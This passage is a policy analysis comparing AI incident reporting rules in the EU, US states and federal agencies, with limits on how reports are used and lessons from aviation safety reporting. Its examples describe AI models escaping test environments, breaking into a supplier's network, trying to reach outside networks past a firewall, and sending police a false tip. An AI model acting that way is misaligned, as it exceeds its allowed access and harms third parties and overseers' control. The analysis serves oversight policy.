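In the EU, the institution that receives incident reports can also fine the developer. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable models) to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

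The deadlines for these reports come from the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they will comply with the Act. The Act doesn't set a number of days. Signatories promise a first report within 2 days if their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Meta, which declined to sign the code when it came out in 2025, still has to report under the Act but has not promised to meet the code's deadlines.

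The code also asks for more than the American states do. A full report covers the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the developer's response, and the root cause. It also includes any patterns in the developer's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. An investigator could therefore learn much from a European report that a California report leaves out, which makes the European report riskier for the developer if it is shared.

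The supplier break-in looks like a cybersecurity breach that the code covers, if it was serious enough. But the model in that example was unreleased, and the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Signatories to the code are supposed to manage risks throughout a model's life, so a cautious company might report the break-in anyway, though it would be hard to prove that the company had to.

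Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. It still lets them exchange information with each other and circulate warnings, and it does not override duties to provide information under national criminal law. They may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement with those regulators guarantees adequate confidentiality. The general law on access to EU documents allows the Commission to refuse a public request if release would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favors release. These rules restrict who may read a report much more than what an authority may do after reading it.

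The Commission and national authorities can pass information to each other. If a national authority is investigating a high-risk AI system and can't get information about the underlying model, it can ask the Commission's AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. Once the reporting duty in Article 73 applies, companies that provide high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, which must notify the Commission immediately. If a hospital software company reported that its product had failed and injured a patient, the Commission could learn of the failure before the developer of the underlying model had said anything, so the developer has a reason to report first.

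### The federal practices

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report incidents of this kind. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for what others would call advanced AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which companies test their models.

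The document defines an "SI control incident" as an AI agent doing something significant that nobody told it to do and that breaks its operator's limits or safeguards. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases where someone tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the agent was following hostile instructions. The guidance also covers near misses where an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

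The supplier break-in clearly qualifies as a control incident. The two attempts the firewall stopped look like near misses, though a strict reader might also call them incidents if the model was told to stay off outside networks. Either way, the company would have something to report under the federal definitions, but it has nothing to report in California.

NSA (2026) made the definition of a control incident somewhat less clear in its announcement, which described these incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer that relied on the announcement might leave out an event that affected no one outside its own network, even though the guidance would include it.

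The last three of the ten practices concern reporting: "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly". Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance sets up channels for telling NIST, the NSA and CISA about incidents and near misses. The guidance also asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and write after-action reports. A company that followed it would have a much fuller record of an incident than SB 53 requires.

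Separating the last three steps is useful because a company can tell the supplier what happened, give the government a technical account and publish a shorter version, so each audience gets what it needs. A developer also has less reason to call a serious incident minor when no prosecutor reads the same report, but only if the reports stay separate. The NSA is an intelligence agency, CISA defends networks and NIST writes standards, so a developer that shares information with one of them will want to know whether the others will receive it too. The document is voluntary guidance, so it cannot by itself give the developer a legal right to stop others from passing on its report.

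The guidance says that some of its practices may depend on an incident's severity, but it leaves severity scores for future work and tells each company to set its own for now. Two companies could therefore rate the same kind of break-in differently. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarizes a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants, also lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities as future work.

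### The White House demand

The week before the guidance came out, the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, had told developers much more bluntly to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products. An incident that Anthropic itself had reported to the government prompted the request. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

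A legal basis for the demand is hard to find. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan notes that its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The meeting built on an accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". No published penalty applies to a developer just for ignoring the demand.

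It may still have good reasons to comply. The government is a large customer, and its agencies could use their other powers against a company that had embarrassed them. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and a vice chair, Emil Michael, is a senior defense official. Michael's job is to build the system companies will use to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems.

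Reports made under the demand are still voluntary, because no law compels them. But unlike an invitation, the demand carries a threat of unspecified consequences, which makes silence riskier. Developers still cannot judge the risk of disclosing, since nobody has said who will read the reports or whether they can lead to prosecution. The developers most likely to respond are those that expect the government to find out anyway.

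### One event, several clocks

The main regimes compare as follows.

| Regime | Deadline | First recipient | Where the report can go next | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, police or another authority | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
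| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, who enforces the law | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Other EU and national authorities; some foreign regulators | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
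| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | None that binds | NIST, NSA and CISA | No binding limit | None |
| Super Intelligence Force demand | Immediately | Federal officials, through a system still under design | Not yet settled | None announced |

To see how these rules overlap, suppose a large developer has signed the EU code and sells its model in both the United States and Europe. At 9 a.m. on March 1, 2027, the developer discovers that the model has escaped its control, broken into the network of a hospital chain with sites in California and Belgium, and shut down equipment, injuring a patient. The developer also determines that morning that this was a critical safety incident.

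The task force wants to be told immediately. If other patients are in imminent danger, California requires a call to a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on March 2. The code's deadline is March 3 if the disruption to the hospitals is serious and irreversible, or March 6 if the event is only a serious cybersecurity breach. If New York's law applies, its report is due by 9 a.m. on March 4. California's Office of Emergency Services must receive a report by March 16.

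The hospital chain may also have to report. A federal rule will require critical infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). CISA missed the September date, and the rule was still waiting for White House review on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Once the rule is in force, CISA could receive and compare the victim's and the developer's accounts of the same break-in.

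The deadlines are harder to manage because they call for different things. The developer has to write its most urgent reports when it knows the least, so the early versions may contradict the later ones. If overseers then share the reports, a prosecutor could compare the March 2 version with the March 16 version and treat an honest correction as evidence of concealment. The obvious defense is to have lawyers limit every early report to what nobody could dispute, which makes it less useful to an overseer trying to stop the attack.

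None of the state deadlines starts when the event happens. In a case Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but the company noticed only in late September and told the police in early October. Under a rule that counts from discovery, the first two months would not count toward the deadline. Such a rule is fair to a company that could not have known about an incident sooner, but it gives companies less reason to look for incidents.

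### Serious events with no clock

Many serious events trigger no reporting deadline, at least under state law. The best-known example is OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which California concluded fell below its threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and Pho reports that Wiener thinks the narrower approach was a mistake. It is unclear whether the broader bill would have made developers more candid, since a wider duty to report also gives officials more information they can pass on.

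Johnson reports that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer of 2026. This is a guess, and most of those escapes may have been trivial. But if it is anywhere near right, the states' mandatory reports leave out nearly everything overseers could learn about escapes.

The federal practices cover these events and the near misses that preceded them, but they are voluntary. So the United States has binding rules only for rare disasters. Those rules carry small fines and let recipients pass reports on fairly freely. The earlier model suggests this system will fail for incidents that are well hidden, legally optional to report and embarrassing if they reach a prosecutor. Companies have the most reason to stay quiet about these, and the federal practices don't promise to keep reports from prosecutors.

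### Recommendations on passing reports on

Researchers who study incident reporting systems broadly agree that overseers need more reports, and that one report often has to serve several overseers. Wei and Heim warn against using a single system for every purpose, and suggest that governments may need a separate one for each. Learning from accidents and punishing those responsible usually require opposite designs, they argue, and systems that try to do both are rare.

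When incident reports go to separate systems, somebody has to connect them. Wei and Heim give the example of pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison control centers, state governments, federal agencies and international bodies all report or share data. One option they discuss for AI is a "federated" arrangement, in which governments, companies and nonprofits keep their own systems but use a common reporting standard. The developer in the hospital example would then not have to write several accounts. A common format would also make accounts easier to copy and compare, so without limits on how the reports can be used, it could make developers more cautious about what they disclose.

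Wei and Heim's warning applies directly to SB 53. California collects reports through an emergency office, as a system meant for learning from incidents might, but it also lets that office and the attorney general send them to almost any part of government. If developers come to see reporting to the office as reporting to the attorney general, they will probably give it the four required items and little else.

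According to Hoefer's summary, a 2026 paper from the think tank GovAI on improving frontier AI incident reporting regimes recommends extending them to near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. A mandatory rule for near misses would be nearly impossible to enforce without candor. Hoefer adds that a report describing what failed and what engineers knew at the time could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

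Singer, Bateman and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, are more concerned that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents in the first place. They also count how the state triages that information (sorts it by urgency and importance) among the early choices that will shape its approach for years. Triage matters for onward sharing because an office that can't tell a grave report from a routine one will tend to forward either everything or nothing. Members of the Carnegie group have since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of them will now see the reporting system firsthand.

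## Limits on how a second agency may use a report

California can forward an AI incident report to almost any part of government without restricting what the recipient does with it. Under a use limit, a security agency can still use the report to warn other companies or help fix the security flaw, but no agency can rely on it to punish the developer. In the example with two overseers, the developer's expected loss from disclosing fell from 40 to 4 with this limit.

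That figure depended on overseer B not using the report to find the same facts again. A narrow use limit only stops an agency from presenting the report as evidence. The agency could still read about the supplier break-in, demand the server logs, and use those logs as evidence. A broad limit also stops the agency from using the report to decide where to look.

American courts have dealt with the same problem for witnesses. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may force a reluctant witness to testify if it gives up using the testimony and anything derived from it. If prosecutors later charge the witness, they must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. Few rules on company reports go that far. Four cybersecurity schemes, two American, one Australian and one British, show what governments have promised instead.

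### The US information-sharing law of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the "2015 Act") covers technical information about attacks, such as the address an attack came from or the software flaw it used. If a company follows the Act's procedures, which include removing personal details it knows are unrelated to the threat, nobody can sue it for sharing the information. The protection covers only the sharing, so if a bank tells the government how thieves got in, its customers can still sue over the weak security that let the thieves in.

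Sharing with the government also does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege, the rule that keeps a company's talks with its lawyers confidential. Without a clause saying so, a company that showed the government its lawyers' analysis might lose the right to withhold it from everyone else.

Under the Act, federal, state and local governments may not use the shared information to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement. The word "lawful" weakens this limit considerably, because a regulator that suspects a violation can argue that the activity was not lawful. Agencies may also draw on the information when they write new cybersecurity rules, and prosecutors may use it against certain crimes, including computer fraud and the theft of trade secrets. The Act does not stop a regulator from using its ordinary powers to find the same facts independently.

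Legal protections have had no clear lasting effect on sharing. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of participants in the government's automated exchange fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of threat indicators they shared fell by 93 percent, although the legal protections did not change. The inspector general attributed part of the drop to one federal agency that stopped contributing over security concerns, so the figures are weak evidence about companies' fear of liability. They do suggest that legal protection cannot keep a sharing system going if participants have other reasons to leave.

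A coalition of 35 industry groups has warned that sharing could suffer without the legal protections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The warning is a prediction from groups that benefit from the law. The law's lapse during the 2025 government shutdown might have tested that prediction, but the lapse lasted only about six weeks, and companies that expected Congress to restore the law had little reason to change their habits.

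The protections are now due to expire on December 11, 2026, under a law approved on September 2, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Congress had revived them in a funding package after the shutdown, and by May the White House was pressing for a longer renewal (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A company deciding in early December whether to share something sensitive can't know whether the law will still protect it at the end of the month.

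### CIRCIA

Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), a coming rule will require infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The law also provides for a good deal of sharing between agencies. For instance, a federal agency that receives a company's report of a cyber incident must pass it to CISA within 24 hours.

In return, the law has a stronger use limit than the 2015 Act. No federal, state or local government may use information about an incident to regulate or punish a company if the information was "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency" (CISA). The limit applies whether or not the company's activities were lawful. There is one large exception: a regulator may use the report if it lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA, since the company would otherwise have had to report to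 that regulator directly.

CIRCIA also keeps the report itself, and drafts written only to prepare it, out of court and regulatory proceedings. It does not protect records that exist for other reasons, such as server logs and engineers' emails. The word "solely" also leaves a gap, because a regulator that reads a report and then asks the company for its logs no longer has the information solely through the report. The law doesn't require the government to prove that it would have obtained the information without the report, as *Kastigar* does for witnesses' testimony.

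Prosecutors can use a report more freely than regulators can. Agencies may use it to investigate or prosecute crimes arising from the incident, usually the hackers' crimes.

The limit also gives companies a reason to report before they are forced to. If CISA believes a company has failed to report, it can ask for the information and then issue a subpoena. If the answers to the subpoena suggest grounds for enforcement or prosecution, CISA may send them to the Justice Department or a regulator, and the use limit no longer applies. Disclosing facts in a report is therefore much safer for a company than disclosing them in reply to a subpoena. The law gives voluntary reports the same protections as required ones.

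Nobody can yet measure whether these limits work, because organizations don't have to report until CISA's rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organizations, but the rule is still not final.

### Australia's limited-use obligation

Australia adopted its use limit because its cyber agency had trouble getting victims of cyberattacks to talk to it. In 2021 Rachel Noble, then head of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), told a parliamentary committee about a well-known company that had been hacked. ASD learned of the attack from the news. The company was reluctant to talk at first and was still slow to cooperate five days later. By day 14 ASD could offer only generic advice. Three months later the company's network was infected again. Noble said that in some cases ASD had spent nearly a week negotiating with lawyers for basic information.

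Noble was supporting a bill to give the government more power to step in during attacks, so she had reason to pick a bad case, and one case can't show how common such delays were. But in 2023 the government also said businesses had raised the same worry, that what they told ASD might reach a regulator.

The resulting obligation took effect at the end of November 2024. It covers information that a company voluntarily gives to ASD or to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the official who leads the response to major attacks. Either may pass it to other agencies for purposes such as responding to the incident, but neither they nor the recipients may use it to investigate or enforce a breach of civil or regulatory law by the company. This limit is broader than CIRCIA's because it covers investigations as well as evidence. As the law is written, a privacy regulator that receives the information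 could not use it to decide which logs to demand.

The police may still use the information to investigate a crime, but in most cases a court can't admit it as evidence against the company, even in a criminal trial. Coroners and royal commissions are exempt from the limit. Regulators keep all their own powers, so if the privacy regulator learns of the breach from a customer, or from the notice the company must file when personal data is stolen, it can investigate as usual. The government says the obligation is not a safe harbor, since the company remains liable for what it did.

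ASD responded to more than 1,200 incidents in the year to June 2025, 11 percent more than the year before. The obligation was in force for seven months of that year, so it may have contributed to the increase, but attacks may also have become more common. ASD also warned organizations of possible malicious activity more than 1,700 times, an increase of 83 percent, and some of the additional incidents probably began with those warnings.

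### Consent first in the United Kingdom

The British arrangement controls whether information is shared at all. In September 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organizations recover from attacks, signed an agreement with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The NCSC promised not to pass on to the ICO what an organization tells it about an incident unless the organization consents. The restriction is mostly one-way, because the ICO can still share information with the NCSC.

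Requiring a company's consent before the NCSC shares its information with the ICO is simpler than limiting how the ICO may use that information, because nobody has to work out later where the ICO got its evidence. But when a company refuses, the ICO loses the chance to learn from its case, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to consent. The agreement is not legally binding, so a company relies on the NCSC wanting to keep its reputation for discretion.

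The ICO can still get information directly from organizations, which generally have to tell it about a risky breach of personal data within 72 hours. It can also demand documents. In the agreement, the ICO said it would look for ways to reduce penalties for organizations that engage with the NCSC.

Two cases suggest that companies do get this credit. In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced Computer Software Group, which supplies the National Health Service, £3.07 million over a ransomware attack. This was about half of what it had first proposed, and its reasons for the reduction included the company's work with the NCSC, the police and the health service. In October 2025 it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million instead of a planned £45 million, and engagement with the NCSC was again one of several reasons it gave. Outsiders can't tell how much of either reduction was for working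 with the NCSC, so it's hard for other companies to count on the credit.

The number of reports to the NCSC fell after the agreement, from 2,005 in the year before it to 1,957 in the year after and 1,727 in the year after that, so the totals show no sign that companies became more willing to come forward. Over the same period, the number of attacks that the NCSC rated nationally significant rose sharply. The agreement was mainly meant to get companies to speak up sooner and tell the NCSC more, but the totals can't show whether they did, because they include reports from many sources.

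### Rules written for victims

All four schemes are based on the assumption that the company reporting an incident is mainly a victim, which may have been careless but was attacked by someone else. A developer whose model breaks into another company's server is in a position closer to the attacker's.

Under the 2015 Act, the developer could probably share the technique its model used to get into the supplier's server, because the Act covers methods of exploiting a weakness. An explanation of why the engineers gave the model network access, or why nobody read the logs for a week, fits the Act's definition much less well. Prosecutors may also use shared information in cases involving certain crimes, including computer fraud. It is unsettled whether a company commits that crime when its model acts without instructions, so a cautious lawyer would advise against taking the risk.

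CIRCIA's duty to report would fall mainly on the supplier, because its systems were broken into, and only if its industry is covered and the harm is serious enough. Australia's law likewise protects the organization affected by the incident, so a developer would have to argue that its model's escape made it an affected organization. These schemes may therefore protect the supplier, which has little to fear from a report, but not the developer, which knows far more.

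The two attempts that the firewall blocked are even less well covered. They had no victim, and none of these schemes would clearly apply unless the developer described the attempts as threats to its own network. A use limit for AI would need to name the developer as a protected reporter and cover its model's actions, including failed attempts.

### The November 2026 advice

On November 12, a month after threatening developers, the White House's Super Intelligence Force changed its approach and recommended that agencies limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). Officials said older standards for taking action over cyber incidents might be outdated and discourage reporting.

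Eastland relied on an unnamed official because the meeting was not public. Reuters, which had a statement from an administration spokesperson, gives a different account. In its story, carried by The Express Tribune as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), the relief from legal consequences was for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks, power companies and emergency services. Reuters mentions AI developers separately, in a discussion of national standards for reporting safety incidents. It doesn't mention 12 months, and it describes the relief as one of the options under discussion.

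A White House memo dated December 7 largely settles who is covered. It directs regulatory agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to encourage voluntary sharing, as quoted by Geller (2026) in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. This wording defines the memo's scope by subject rather than by industry. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, called it a message to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure "and other sectors" (The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (2026)). According to 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, the memo concerns individuals and companies that report voluntarily to repair or prevent damage.

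The memo is mainly for infrastructure operators, but it also covers AI developers when they have a cybersecurity matter to report. The supplier break-in would qualify. A test showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen, or that it lied to its evaluators, probably would not, since neither is a cybersecurity incident. Eastland was right that developers could benefit, but made them sound central to the plan.

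The November meeting also treated the 12 months differently, as a period in which agencies should hold back from penalties. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) describes the December memo as giving agencies that time to encourage sharing and propose ways to ease liability. A company that came forward in December 2026 would therefore be relying on protections that most agencies had not yet written. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies remain responsible for fixing the flaws they report.

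The News International calls the memo a temporary fix in case Congress does not renew the 2015 Act. A president can ask agencies to be lenient with companies that report, but the fix can only be partial, because it takes an act of Congress to stop customers from suing or to exempt competitors from antitrust law. State attorneys general don't answer to the president either, and California's is suing OpenAI.

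Federal prosecutors have promised little. On December 3 the Justice Department said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI but would "investigate and prosecute" misconduct involving it (Smalley 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

If overseer A in the two-overseer model is a federal agency following the memo and overseer B is a state attorney general, the memo does not change the developer's choice. It helps only when the developer fears a federal penalty.

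An agency that makes a temporary promise also has to state what happens to existing reports when the promise ends. Suppose an agency limits liability until December 2027 and a developer reports a break-in that November. If the agency may use the report from January on, the developer has gained only two months of protection. To be of much use, the limit has to keep protecting reports made before it expires for as long as the agency has them.

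### Whether use limits shelter negligence

One objection to a use limit is that it protects careless companies. Suppose the company in the invented case knew that its files contained old passwords and let the model search those files anyway. It reports the break-in, and the regulator that would normally fine it cannot use the report. The supplier has lost data and a more careful competitor has spent money on precautions, while the careless company has gained protection just by filing a report.

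A company could also abuse a broad limit. If it suspects an investigation is coming, it can rush to report its worst facts, and the agency may then struggle to show that it found them independently. Prosecutors faced a similar problem, though no one had planned it, in the case of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair. North testified to Congress on the promise that prosecutors would not use his words. The prosecutors sealed the evidence they already had, but an appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because witnesses might have drawn on his testimony.

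Defenders of use limits answer that the limits protect the report, not the conduct it describes. The four schemes still let regulators build a case from logs, victims' complaints or breach notices, and the fines for Advanced and Capita show that a company can cooperate with a security agency and still pay millions. AI incidents may suit this approach better than North's trial did, because reading a report can change a witness's testimony but not a server log. An agency can also keep its investigators away from the reports and record what they knew before each report arrived.

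The schemes also exclude some of the worst cases. CIRCIA withdraws its use limit when a company has to be subpoenaed, Australia lets the police investigate crimes, and the White House memo leaves companies responsible for repairs. An AI scheme could also exclude false reports and developers that report a flaw, leave it open and have the same incident again. But each exclusion makes the promise less certain. If negligence were excluded, the limit would be nearly worthless, because a developer can rarely be sure that nobody will call it negligent.

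In a hypothetical example, careless developers cause 100 incidents, and overseers would find 30 percent of them without reports. With no use limit, developers report 20 incidents and overseers find 24 of the other 80, so they know about 44 and can punish all of them. With a use limit, developers report 60 and overseers find 12 of the other 40, so they know about 72. They can punish only the 30 that they find, or would have found, independently. Overseers therefore learn about 28 more incidents with the limit but can punish 14 fewer.

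That looks like a good trade for an overseer trying to prevent the next break-in. The overseer could also make up for the lost deterrence by raising the penalty by about half for incidents it finds independently. The higher penalty would not discourage reporting, as long as a report does not make independent discovery more likely.

But the example assumes that the limit triples the number of reports. If developers still reported only 20, overseers would know about the same 44 incidents as before and could punish 14 fewer. In that case the objection is correct, and no measurement from the four schemes rules it out. The objection is strongest for incidents that the developer would have reported anyway, because the law required it or the victim already knew. A use limit weakens enforcement least for events like the two blocked attempts, which an overseer has almost no chance of punishing because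 it would never have heard of them without a report.

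## Confidential reporting to a neutral body

A use limit protects the reporter only if the agency that reads the report doesn't misuse it. Another approach keeps the report away from anyone who could punish the reporter. A neutral body receives it, removes the names of the people and the company, and passes on only this *de-identified report*. American aviation has used this approach for fifty years.

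### How the American system works

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, and all 92 people aboard died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

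The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting program in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA soon asked NASA to run it because it realized pilots would not trust an agency that could also punish them. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. The FAA pays for the system but does not see who submits reports.

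Suppose a pilot taxis onto a runway without permission and reports it on a form that has a strip for the pilot's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. An analyst may phone the pilot to clarify a detail, which would be impossible if the report were anonymous from the start. NASA then returns the strip to the pilot with a time stamp, removes anything else that could identify the people involved, and eventually destroys the original. If the report describes a fixable hazard, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever has the authority to fix it. Less than 20 percent of reports go into the ASRS database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*.

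The returned strip is also a receipt that can spare the pilot a penalty. Under the terms in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports, and it may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish a violation. This is the broad kind of use limit. If the FAA learns of the pilot's mistake another way, such as from the control tower, it can investigate as usual and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the violation was inadvertent, the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years, and the pilot filed the report within 10 days. In the terms of the two-overseer model, the pilot gets both a use limit, because filing doesn't make the pilot easier to catch, and credit, because filing can reduce the penalty if the FAA finds out another way.

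The protection has exclusions. NASA leaves the names on reports of crimes and accidents. It sends both kinds to the FAA, and also sends crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. A pilot who broke a rule deliberately, or whose mistake shows a lack of competence, cannot get the waiver. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

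### What ten thousand reports a month can tell us

NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the program's early days. It has received more than 2.3 million reports in total and issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. The 8,846 reports in February 2026 included 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 266 from controllers.

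The growth in reports is a poor measure of trust in NASA, because most reports no longer come directly from the reporter. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA estimates that it will receive about 126,000 aviation reports a year. Airlines will forward about 107,100 of these from their own reporting programs, and only about 15 percent will come directly. Some pilots probably file mainly to get the receipt. The count also depends on how much people fly. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the industry.

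Still, the system gets people to report their own mistakes in large numbers, for about $3 million a year, or $24 a report. It can also lead to fixes, although NASA cannot order anyone to make them. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

The American system has always had both a neutral recipient and a promise of leniency, so we can't tell from its totals which of them matters more. We need evidence from places where the rules changed.

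### Denmark before and after 2001

In 1997, a freedom of information request forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports it had received. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007) in *Learning from Incidents*. The accident investigation board also stopped giving the authority supplementary information. The forced release therefore reduced what the authority learned from both the industry and another overseer.

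This is some of the most direct evidence on onward sharing, because the change was in who could read the reports. But it comes from one slide in a talk that an official of the same authority gave ten years later, and the slide doesn't give the underlying counts.

A Danish law that took effect in August 2001 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report safety problems, and those who don't can be fined. In return, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), someone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline over the event, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and an official who leaks a reporter's identity can be punished.

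As a result, Danish air traffic controllers' reports of aircraft getting too close to each other about tripled in the first year, from 15 to between 40 and 50. These figures come from a 2004 guide by GAIN Working Group E, part of an international network for sharing aviation safety information, which drew on the work of Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control. The guide is also an early source for what is probably the most famous statistic in safety reporting, that the controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. It gives totals of 15 for the year before and 980 for the first year. These totals apparently aren't comparable, because the 15 were all reports of aircraft getting too close, while the 980 included every kind of event that controllers now had to report, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure.

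*Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark presented to the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, gives a lower figure for flight operations. Pilots already had a form for these reports, and the number they filed rose by more than 75 percent. The Danish authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, about 24 percent of them from air traffic control. Christensen puts the average through March 2007 at about 3,700 a year, so the early increase lasted.

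The law made reporting compulsory, confidential and immune from punishment in the same month. Naviair also hired investigators, briefed its controllers on the new system and began telling people what had come of their reports. Any of these changes could account for much of the increase.

### A prosecution in the Netherlands

In December 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet was speeding down a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across it. They stopped in time and nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged the air traffic controllers, and in November 2002 a court found three of them guilty but imposed no punishment. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) mentions only two controllers.

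People often say the case cut controllers' incident reports by half. Moxon gave the figure in an early FlightGlobal article and quoted Eric Kroese, the head of the Dutch air traffic control provider: "We are still suffering because of it." SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* repeats the figure but describes the drop as occurring over the years of the legal proceedings. The provider had strongly opposed the prosecution, so it was not a neutral source.

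Houtman (2009), in *What Is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*, blames the drop in controllers' reports on the sentencing. But a chart of the reports from 1999 to 2008 has its low point in 2001, a year before the November 2002 verdict. Fear of the continuing case could explain the early drop, but so could something unrelated.

Houtman had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before joining the air traffic control provider, and openly criticized the prosecution of honest mistakes. But the thesis includes evidence on the other side. Two Dutch airlines that had gone through criminal investigations after accidents said they had seen no fall in reports. In interviews, pilots and controllers seldom put fear of prosecution first among their reasons for not reporting. They also mentioned shame and the trouble of filling in the form.

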